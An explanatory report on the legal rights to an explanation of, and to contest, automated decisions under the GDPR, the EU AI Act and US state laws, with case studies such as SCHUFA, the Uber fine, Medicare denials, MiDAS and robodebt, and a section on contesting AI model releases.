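The EU Court of Justice interpreted Article 15 in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found CK insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and a federal court found that the agency had failed to do so. But the City of Vienna, responsible for enforcing that ruling, thought the agency had already provided enough information. CK challenged the city before Vienna's administrative court, which asked the EU court what the law required.

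The Court held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the organisation used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court tied the duty to the right to contest, because people cannot contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it. It also suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells someone how far different data would have changed the result, might be good enough.

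The May 2026 paper argues that "meaningful information" under the GDPR could include what-if access and the extent to which equally good models disagree. The judgment does not go that far, and a lender that trains only one model would have no disagreement to report.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers most of the stand-alone systems that the Act lists as high-risk, and applies when an organisation bases a decision on a system's output, even if a human takes part in the decision. A person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

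It is unclear when people can start to use Article 86. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of its provisions, including this one. Less than a week before that date, an amending regulation entered into force with fixed delays for high-risk obligations, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, now have until 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, and the European Commission's original proposal delayed only parts of the chapter on high-risk systems. If the final regulation does the same, the right has applied since August 2026. But the delayed parts include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that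 its system does not yet count as one. A loan applicant can rely on Article 86 with confidence only from 2 December 2027.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from having to explain more, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would endanger such secrets. The Court ruled out such a general exclusion. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

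The organisation therefore no longer judges its own claim. But the person may never see the decisive material, and an official who examines it alone can miss what the person would have noticed. Suppose the loan applicant's bank showed an official its formula and her recorded debt of 35. The official would confirm that 45 is less than 50 and find nothing wrong. Only the applicant knows that she actually owes 25. The bank can show her the recorded figure without revealing how it weighs debt against income.

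### When a lawful explanation does not help

Tajouri and colleagues argue that compliance with the law can leave people without an explanation they can use. Their example is Parcoursup, the platform that has handled applications to French universities since 2018. Its designers consider it fully compliant with French law and the GDPR. Most rejected applicants do not dispute that. They believe that good students deserve a place on the course of their choice, and they want to know why they did not get one. But the platform's help service concentrates on how the algorithm works, and universities often send standard replies, partly because a single department can receive 500 to 1,000 requests a year.

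The case is good evidence of dissatisfaction, but it does not quite show that the explanations were useless. If there are more good candidates than places, some will be unhappy with even an honest and specific answer.

The loan example tests the criticism more clearly. A letter telling the applicant that she needed an income of 42.5 might explain the logic well enough to meet the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard without revealing the error. So the criticism is right about the explanation on its own. It is less convincing against the GDPR as a whole, because Article 15 also entitles her to the data, which would show the recorded debt of 35, but she would have to know to ask for it unless the bank had enclosed the figures with its refusal. The criticism is stronger if she is objecting to the required score of 50. Tajouri and colleagues note that the GDPR contains no explicit duty to justify a decision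 and that the AI Act avoids the word "justification".

Even an explicit duty to give reasons may not produce useful ones. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms that restrict someone's content must state the rule they applied and why the content falls under it. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, examined 25 such statements from 25 platforms in a public database. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the rule applied. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. A person whose post is removed under a rule against "harmful content" cannot dispute the platform's reasoning without knowing what it considered harmful about the post.

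### Evidence about training and release

An outsider who disputes the release of an AI model starts out knowing less than the loan applicant, who can recognise a false figure about her own debt. The outsider does not know what the developer's tests found or what its staff warned about. After a public release, anyone can gather some evidence by querying the model and seeing how it behaves, but outsiders cannot do this with a model that the company uses only internally.

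A challenger needs more than an account of how the model produces its outputs. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that people who contest a system also need to know an organisation's reasons for developing and deploying it. For a release, the closest thing to the bank's score of 50 is a threshold in the developer's published safety framework, such as a promise not to release a model above a certain level of risk without particular safeguards. The threshold is useful to a challenger only if a test result could clearly breach it. She could not check a result against a promise to release models when the risks are acceptable.

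Evaluation results then play the same part as the figures in the applicant's file. The challenger needs both the scores and the test conditions: which version of the model the company tested, whether safeguards were switched on, and how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities. A result from an earlier version may be as misleading as an old credit record. If two equally defensible tests fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the disagreement resembles predictive multiplicity and is a reason to look again, though it does not prove that the model is dangerous.

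Records of internal dissent come closer to the kind of evidence that would justify overruling a decision. Suppose a safety researcher warned before the release that the tests had missed a serious risk. The warning shows what the company knew, though it doesn't show that the release was wrong, since experts disagree about most large decisions. A challenger can ask how the company responded, and a developer with a reasoned reply on file is in a much better position than one that ignored the warning.

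The date of that reply matters because a company can easily think of good reasons after a decision has gone badly. Brandes proposes that whoever makes a decision should record it at the time. A reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to see why the decision was made and what it does not establish. The reader should also be able to challenge the decision, and to work through it again or see why that is impossible. Brandes's examples include an image cleared for a campaign, but the standard would also suit a model release.

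Software can check such records only for form. In Brandes's tests, a basic automatic check accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were all blank, and a false record passed every check. Record-keeping can also change what people write. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting the content of records or falsifying them. Researchers who expect outsiders to read their objections may raise them informally instead of writing them down.

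Developers also have stronger reasons for secrecy than a credit agency, because details of a dangerous ability could help someone misuse it. The GDPR right does not cover a general decision to release a model, but the Court's solution in *Dun & Bradstreet* could be adapted so that a regulator or court reads the evidence in confidence. Even then, a record written only by the party under examination cannot prove that nothing is missing, a problem Brandes takes from earlier work on AI agents. The regulator would also need evidence from outside the company's files, such as its own tests of the model or private interviews with the employees who objected.

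## The right to contest automated decisions in data-protection law

An applicant who finds an incorrect debt in her file still needs a rule that makes the bank reconsider its decision. Article 22 of the GDPR provides one for decisions made by software alone. Some Europeans have had protection against such decisions since the 1970s, but the right to contest them is much newer.

### From French courts to the GDPR

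*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to France's data-protection law of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when a decision involved assessing someone's behaviour.

In October 1995 the EU adopted a data-protection directive whose Article 15 applied the idea much more widely. The article gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a company or public body based solely on automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. A company could still automate decisions about a contract if it granted the person's request or had suitable safeguards, such as letting the person give their point of view.

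The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 keeps the basic right and mentions profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. It adds a right to human intervention and to contest the decision. These additions matter because a company can let people express their point of view without replying.

### Conditions, exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when an organisation makes a decision about someone based solely on automated processing, and the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The automatic refusal of an online credit application also qualifies, since the GDPR itself gives it as an example, but most targeted advertising does not qualify.

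Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's data-protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2017 under which human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is meaningful. If a loan officer signs every refusal without opening the file, the decision is still solely automated. But if the officer reads the file and sometimes disagrees with the model, the refusal falls outside Article 22, and the applicant cannot use the article to contest it even if the officer was wrong.

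Newer rules fill part of this gap. *Approaches adopted to the "right to contest" AI decisions* (Svetlichnaya, 2025) describes the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing. The European Commission had proposed a right to contest the assessment, but the final text gives consumers a right to request a review by the lender. EU countries had until 20 November 2026 to start applying it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, also covers decisions that are not solely automated. States that join must ensure that people have enough information to contest decisions that an AI system "substantially informed". Because this duty falls on governments, an applicant could not rely on it directly against a bank.

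Article 22 allows a solely automated decision only when it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. A bank would probably rely on the contract exception. An organisation can base such a decision on sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

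An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the organisation relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

The GDPR does not specify how an organisation should handle a challenge. It sets no deadline for a reply and does not require a reviewer from outside the organisation. Lyons and colleagues found that official guidance pointed to an internal review by whoever made the decision, but left open how to carry it out.

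It is unclear whether a person has to take part in the review. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) discusses whether people must use the three safeguards together or can use them separately. If they must be used together, someone at the bank has to be involved when the applicant contests her refusal. If she can contest the decision without asking for human intervention, the bank could correct its record of her debt, run the model again and send her a new automated decision.

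That might suit an applicant whose only complaint is a wrong figure. It would be useless to someone whose savings are not an input to the model, because her application would fail again for the same reason. She should therefore ask for all three safeguards.

### A prohibition or a right to object

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions, and lawyers have disagreed about what this means. Some read it as a prohibition, so an organisation must qualify for one of the three exceptions before it automates a significant decision. Others think the organisation may automate such decisions until someone objects.

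Whether Article 22 is a prohibition or only a right to object makes a large difference in practice. If it is only a right to object, a bank can automate every refusal and deal separately with the few applicants who know about the right. If it is a prohibition, a regulator can act against the bank even when no applicant has objected.

The 2017 guidelines adopted the prohibition reading. As Svetlichnaya explains, they treat the basic protection as passive, so it applies whether or not the person does anything. The safeguards are active rights that people have to invoke, and they apply only where an exception permits the automated decision. The odd result is that the explicit right to contest belongs to people subject to lawful automated decisions, while those subject to unlawful ones have to rely on the prohibition itself, usually by complaining to a regulator or going to court.

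The EU Court of Justice also read Article 22 as a prohibition in December 2023. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article as part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The new version would simply list the cases in which organisations may take solely automated decisions. It would also let them rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

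The part of the package that delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems became law in July 2026, but the GDPR amendments were in a separate proposal. Those amendments had apparently not taken effect by October 2026, when Rijo still described the original Article 22, with its three exceptions, as the current rule.

### SCHUFA and the company that makes the score

The 2023 ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen*, is usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to the claimant, OQ, after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA about its data and calculation, but SCHUFA described its method only in general terms. Hesse's data-protection authority declined to take the matter further. OQ challenged that decision before the administrative court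 in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU court.

SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. According to the National Law Review, the Court rejected this argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The law firm Noerr notes that the Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.

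The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's action had counted as a decision, OQ would have had to ask the lender to explain the score, and the lender probably did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty under Article 22. The ruling places that duty on the company that has the information. The Court built on this ruling in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment.

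The ruling did not make credit scores illegal. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. It also did not define what counts as drawing strongly on a score. A bank that refuses nine in ten applicants who score below a certain level clearly draws strongly on the score, even if an employee signs each letter. The answer is less clear if the score is one of six things the employee considers and the bank often lends to people with poor scores.

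A claim against the credit agency helps a loan applicant because correcting the score there can prevent the same mistake at the next lender. But the agency cannot give her the loan, so she may have to contest the score with the agency and the refusal with the bank, and the bank may wait for the agency before acting.

### Could the ruling reach the supplier of a general-purpose model?

Lölfing and Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, read the SCHUFA case to mean that a step before the final decision can itself fall under Article 22. If a bank asks another company's general-purpose language model to assess applicants and nearly always follows its recommendations, a recommendation to refuse resembles SCHUFA's score.

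But SCHUFA chose which data to use, designed the calculation and produced a score about OQ for its own business. Under the GDPR, an organisation that determines the purposes and means of processing personal data is a controller, and controllers must provide the safeguards in Article 22. A company that only processes data on a customer's behalf is a processor. If the bank writes the instructions, sends the applicant's bank statements and chooses what to do with the answer, the model's supplier will often be a processor, and the applicant's claim is against the bank. If the bank downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, the supplier never handles her data.

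The argument from *SCHUFA* is stronger against a supplier that sells a finished product for assessing borrowers or job applicants. If the supplier chooses the criteria, combines customers' data with its own and returns a score that banks or employers rarely question, it does much the same work as a credit agency. This should hold whether or not the product is built on a general-purpose model.

Even a broad reading would cover only outputs about particular people. A developer's decisions about what data to train a model on and when to release it are not decisions about the loan applicant. They may affect how well the model analyzes her bank statements, but she cannot contest them under *SCHUFA*. At most she could challenge the resulting assessment, and a regulator that received many similar complaints might then look for a fault in the model.

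### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. Reuters described it as the second-largest GDPR fine, after Meta's €1.2 billion fine.

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human-rights group, filed a collective complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020 and added to it the following year, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, France's data-protection authority. The European Data Protection Board gives the exact number as 171 in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there, and under the GDPR the authority in that country leads the investigation.

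The authority examined events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud, such as an apparent detour to raise the fare. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. Deactivation cut off drivers' income from Uber. The authority found that no person had been involved in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. It said Uber had since stopped the violations.

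Uber told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the decision, and that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. As Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

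The number of drivers may matter to the size of the fine, but the figure of 126 covers only one year and one reason for deactivation. The regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover, and the legal maximum is 4 per cent of turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion.

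The chance to dispute a suspension is a weaker defence if the regulator has the facts right. Article 22 requires a later appeal as one of the safeguards when an exception applies, but an appeal does not make a prohibited decision lawful. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at the decisions first.

In *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes the decision's finding that Uber violated the drivers' "right not to be subject to" automated decisions. The authority nevertheless enforced that right as a prohibition, so it did not have to show that each driver had first objected to Uber.

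A driver acting alone might have persuaded Uber to restore his account, but he would have struggled to show that nobody had reviewed hundreds of other deactivations. The group could pool the drivers' cases, and the regulator could investigate the system behind them. But the fine came about six years after the complaint, and the money does not go to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped the drivers obtain their data, was preparing a class action for compensation, its founder told Reuters.

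### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Article 22B restricts decisions based on sensitive data, and Article 22C sets out the safeguards. Article 22D lets ministers make more detailed rules.

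UK organisations no longer need one of the three EU exceptions to automate most significant decisions. A bank in London can refuse loans automatically if it tells applicants about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The duty to let people contest therefore covers automated decisions that the EU would prohibit. But the UK's approach relies more on safeguards that apply after the decision. If Uber's software suspended a British driver, he could demand a review but might lose a week's income before it happened.

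California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and the state approved them that September. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, must notify people beforehand and generally let them opt out. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. This exception gives businesses a reason to build an appeals process, but it also lets them choose which protection people get.

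The second route is an employment law, SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must check its output against other information, such as personnel records or witness interviews. The employer cannot use output that the reviewer cannot corroborate.

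SB 947 therefore covers many decisions that Article 22 would exclude because a person took part. Afterwards, the worker gets a written notice with a contact and has a right to ask for a description of the data the system used. But the employer does the check before acting, without giving the worker a hearing. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers about the systems in advance, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought its notification requirements were too broad.

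Enforcement is also limited. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation. Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can impose or seek penalties, and workers cannot sue. A large employer could easily afford $500 for one unlawful dismissal, so the law will have most effect if officials find the same violation in many cases.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and later postponed its start to June 2026. It has since enacted the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, and an interim draft of the rules to implement that act appeared on 6 October 2026. *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on the draft by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, who asked for reasons specific to each decision. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but one who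 learns that the employer counted four months of experience and required twelve can check the record or dispute how the employer applied the requirement.

Thornhill also proposed that reviewers should have authority to change a decision, that people should be protected from avoidable harm while they wait, and that the organisation should record what the reviewer considered. The proposal about waiting would matter most to someone like the suspended driver. These are one commenter's suggestions, and Colorado may not adopt them.

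### An individual right and its design

In the United States, proposals to regulate AI have mostly focused on systems as a whole, such as through audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people should also have an individual right to contest AI decisions. They base this on the American tradition of due process, under which people can respond before or after the government takes something important from them. They would extend due process to private companies and adapt it for decisions that software makes quickly and in very large numbers.

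Kaminski and Urban compare possible designs for a right to contest along two dimensions. The first is how much the law specifies in advance. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises their distinction between a contestation rule, which sets out details such as notice and deadlines, and a contestation standard, which states that people may contest and leaves the procedure to be worked out later. The second is whether the law provides only a procedure or also gives people substantive grounds on which they can win. Combining the two dimensions produces their four archetypes.

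They also study four existing schemes. Judged by those definitions, the schemes fit the archetypes roughly as follows.

| | Mainly a procedure | Procedure with substantive grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Details fixed in advance** | US notice-and-takedown rules for online copyright complaints | US Fair Credit Billing Act, for disputed credit-card charges |
| **Details left for later** | Right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR | EU "right to be forgotten", for removing personal information from search results |

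The Fair Credit Billing Act is an example of a detailed dispute scheme. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, and cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The Act also defines "billing error", so the cardholder knows what she has to show.

The copyright rules also set out a detailed procedure. A platform that removes a video after a complaint must normally restore it within a set period if the uploader objects and the complainant does not sue. The platform does not have to decide whether the video infringes copyright. The right to be forgotten gives a person a substantive claim to removal, but search engines have had to work out much of the procedure themselves.

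Article 22 gives the least guidance of the four. Kaminski and Urban describe its right to contest as "barely articulated", a phrase that *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* repeats. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) notes that neither the GDPR nor the regulators' guidelines specify the content or form of the right. This flexibility lets a small lender and a global platform use different procedures, but it also lets each company decide how difficult its decisions are to challenge. A law modelled on the credit-card scheme could instead give the loan applicant 60 days to dispute her refusal, require an answer within 30, and list a wrong debt figure as a ground for reversal.

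### Does an individual right leave the system as it was?

Individual appeals may do little about a fault that affects thousands of people. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* makes this objection with the example of MiDAS, a system Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Between 2013 and 2015 it flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85 per cent of the accusations were false. A state in that position needs to replace or shut down the system rather than wait for tens of thousands of people to appeal.

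The essay also argues that appeals can make results less fair. In 2020, British exam authorities used data to predict grades after cancelling exams during the pandemic, and critics alleged that the predictions favoured wealthier schools. If students could appeal, richer families would probably do so more often. Their appeals might correct some grades that were too low, and might even win undeserved increases. Nobody would appeal against a grade that was too high, so the original advantage would remain. The essay argues instead for a right to be judged by a well-calibrated system, enforced through compulsory audits or an ombudsman.

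Kaminski and Urban have two replies. They want the individual right in addition to regulation of the whole system, so an audit of MiDAS would be compatible with their proposal. They also argue, in a passage that Keller (2022) quotes in *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making*, that contesting individual decisions can reveal whether a system is unfair, inconsistent or arbitrary. Having to give reasons also commits the organisation to a position that others can examine.

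The SCHUFA case supports this reply, because one person's dispute over a credit score produced a ruling that applies to credit agencies across the EU. Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme, is mixed evidence. Successful appeals to a tribunal did not stop it, but in November 2019 the government conceded in *Amato v Commonwealth*, one person's test case in the Federal Court, that the debts were unlawful. An individual challenge can reveal a fault without obliging anyone to correct it elsewhere. It is more likely to change the system if a court can set a precedent, or if a regulator collects similar complaints and can order the organisation to stop.

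The objection about unequal access is harder to answer. A free appeal with a simple form would help, but it would not reach people who do not know that a decision was wrong. The Uber drivers overcame some of these obstacles because an organisation complained on their behalf. Keller thinks this kind of work often needs professional civil-society groups, which can choose a suitable case and pay for expertise. But these groups are self-appointed representatives of the public, sometimes work with for-profit law firms, and cannot take every case. Courts may also require proof of harm, which is difficult to provide when a system harms many people slightly.

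The GDPR is less useful to these groups when no identifiable person's data is at issue. Keller notes that its rights to explanation and contestation serve individual data subjects, and that the regulation was not designed as a general tool for public scrutiny. A group that can complain on behalf of 171 drivers still cannot use Article 22 to challenge a company's plans for a system that has not yet made a decision about anyone.

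Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, describe a move in privacy and AI law towards involving affected groups in how organisations govern AI and data systems. For example, drivers' representatives could have questioned Uber's rating threshold before the software enforced it. Such participation might prevent some wrongful deactivations, but a driver who lost his account would still need a right to contest the decision.

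## How many errors appeals and human review correct

A right to contest decisions corrects only the errors that people challenge. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 automated decisions and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, so 5,000 people suffer an error. If a tenth of them appeal and 80 per cent of those win, the agency corrects 400 errors, or 8 per cent, and leaves 4,600 uncorrected.

The general formula is

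*c* = *a* × *w*

where *c* is the share of errors corrected, *a* is the share of wronged people who appeal, and *w* is the share of those people who win. If the agency makes *N* decisions and gets a share *e* of them wrong, *N* × *e* × (1 − *aw*) errors remain. The corrected share can never be higher than the share who appeal. If the agency handled every appeal perfectly, it would still correct only 10 per cent of its errors. Persuading twice as many wronged people to appeal would raise the figure to 16 per cent.

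Agencies cannot usually publish *a* or *w*, because they do not know who was wronged. They publish the overturn rate, the share of all appeals that succeed. Suppose 500 people whose decisions were right also appeal and lose. The agency reports 1,000 appeals and an overturn rate of 40 per cent. It would report the same numbers if it had made 500 errors and corrected 80 per cent of them, or if it had made 50,000 and corrected fewer than 1 per cent.

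### Refused medical treatment

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that cover people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The plans often require a doctor to get approval before they will pay for expensive treatment. Some insurers use AI to review requests for approval, but the published figures do not separate automated decisions from human ones.

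In 2024 insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health-policy research organisation. KFF also gives older figures for traditional Medicare, which requires approval for far fewer services. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines requests for short-term nursing care after a hospital stay. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

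| Requests | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least in part | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 380,000 denials in 2024 and received no appeal against about 3.6 million others. The number of wrong denials among those 3.6 million cannot be calculated from these figures. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so the error rate may be lower among unappealed denials than among appealed ones. But some people do not appeal because they are too ill or do not know that they can, and their cases may be just as strong. A successful appeal also does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake, because the doctor may have left out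 a document the first time.

An audit of randomly chosen denials avoids the first problem, because it includes people who never appealed. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, HHS OIG sampled 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Experts reviewed the case files, and HHS OIG concluded that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

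If that rate still held in 2024, insurers wrongly denied about 530,000 requests, and appeals corrected up to 71 per cent of them. If instead unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, insurers made about 3.3 million errors and appeals corrected less than 12 per cent. The appeal statistics are compatible with both estimates. The audit suggests that the second is far too pessimistic, but it is old and small. The first overstates the share of errors corrected if many appeals succeeded only because of new documents.

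KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed denials in 2025. That figure covers only non-urgent requests, so it does not show a fall from 80.7 per cent. The newer data is also less complete than the earlier data. Insurers have to publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not the number of appeals, so it is impossible to calculate the share of all denials they reversed.

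The prospect of independent review may affect how insurers decide first appeals. In the same data, the overturn rate was 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own denial. HHS OIG has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look more closely at the first appeal.

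### Removed posts

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people two ways to challenge an online platform that removes their content or suspends their account. Article 20 requires platforms to run an internal complaints system, and Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified independent body, usually for free. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that people can also complain when a platform rejects their report of illegal content.

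*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in the Act's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them. No court could have handled nearly 50 million reversals. But the platforms judged their own mistakes, and the figures do not show how many wrong decisions users left unchallenged.

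The independent bodies more often side with users. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a Berlin body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of the proceedings it concluded. This figure is not an error rate, because in disputes over restricted content where the platform was supposed to send the content for review, User Rights made 66 per cent of its decisions without the information it needed, and it decided nearly all of those for the user. Another body, ACE, made more than 7,000 default decisions because it could not see the content. In the roughly 3,000 cases where it could see the content, it found for the user 59 per cent of the time, which is a better guide to how often platforms were wrong in the cases users disputed.

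Winning may also achieve nothing, because these bodies' decisions do not bind the platforms. The formula therefore needs a third factor, *i*, for the share of successful challenges that the organisation carries out:

*c* = *a* × *w* × *i*

User Rights measured how often complainants finally got what they wanted, a rate that combines *w* and *i*. It was 69 per cent at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and below 7 per cent at Meta's platforms. Some of Eder's co-authors work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, which sells moderation software. They therefore have an interest in the system's success, but they still reported the unfavourable figures for Meta.

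### MiDAS and robodebt

MiDAS and robodebt show how long a fault shared by thousands of decisions can survive individual appeals.

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the MiDAS fraud-detection system in October 2013. When the software found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. It could treat a late or missing reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the disputed amount, plus a penalty of four times that amount.

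About 85 per cent of the 40,195 accusations that the software made alone were false. The agency later reviewed another 22,589 accusations from the same period that had involved employees, and found that 44 per cent of these were also wrong, which meant nearly 10,000 more people had been falsely accused. Human involvement was associated with a lower error rate, although employees may also have received different kinds of cases.

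Many claimants never saw the questionnaire, because it went to an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refund, and by then they had missed the 30-day deadline to appeal. Those who appealed had to show that they personally had not committed fraud. A judge could clear one claimant without finding out how many others the software had accused in the same way.

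Australia's robodebt scheme made a simpler mistake. Welfare payments depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and received benefits for the next six. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden earnings while on benefits. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used this method to claim at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and it collected about A$751 million.

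In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal to the higher division, whose decisions were public. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero. The government could lose individual cases and keep using the method as long as none of them decided whether it was lawful. It did not concede that the method was unlawful until the *Amato* case that November.

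In both schemes, people who appealed knew only their own circumstances. The agency had everyone's records but no duty to check them for the same error. If a successful appeal had obliged the agency to search for similar cases, a few appeals could have corrected tens of thousands of decisions.

### How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

Many laws rely on an employee to catch errors before anyone has to appeal. Under European data-protection guidance, a decision counts as solely automated unless human involvement is meaningful. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and examined whether people could do what such rules expect of them. Twenty of the documents restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that staff could use their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful"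 human input without defining it.

Green concluded from earlier experiments and field studies that people could not reliably oversee algorithms. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the software had recommended for release. Green also objected on political grounds, arguing that a human overseer makes a flawed system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. He wanted agencies to justify in writing their use of an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before they start using it.

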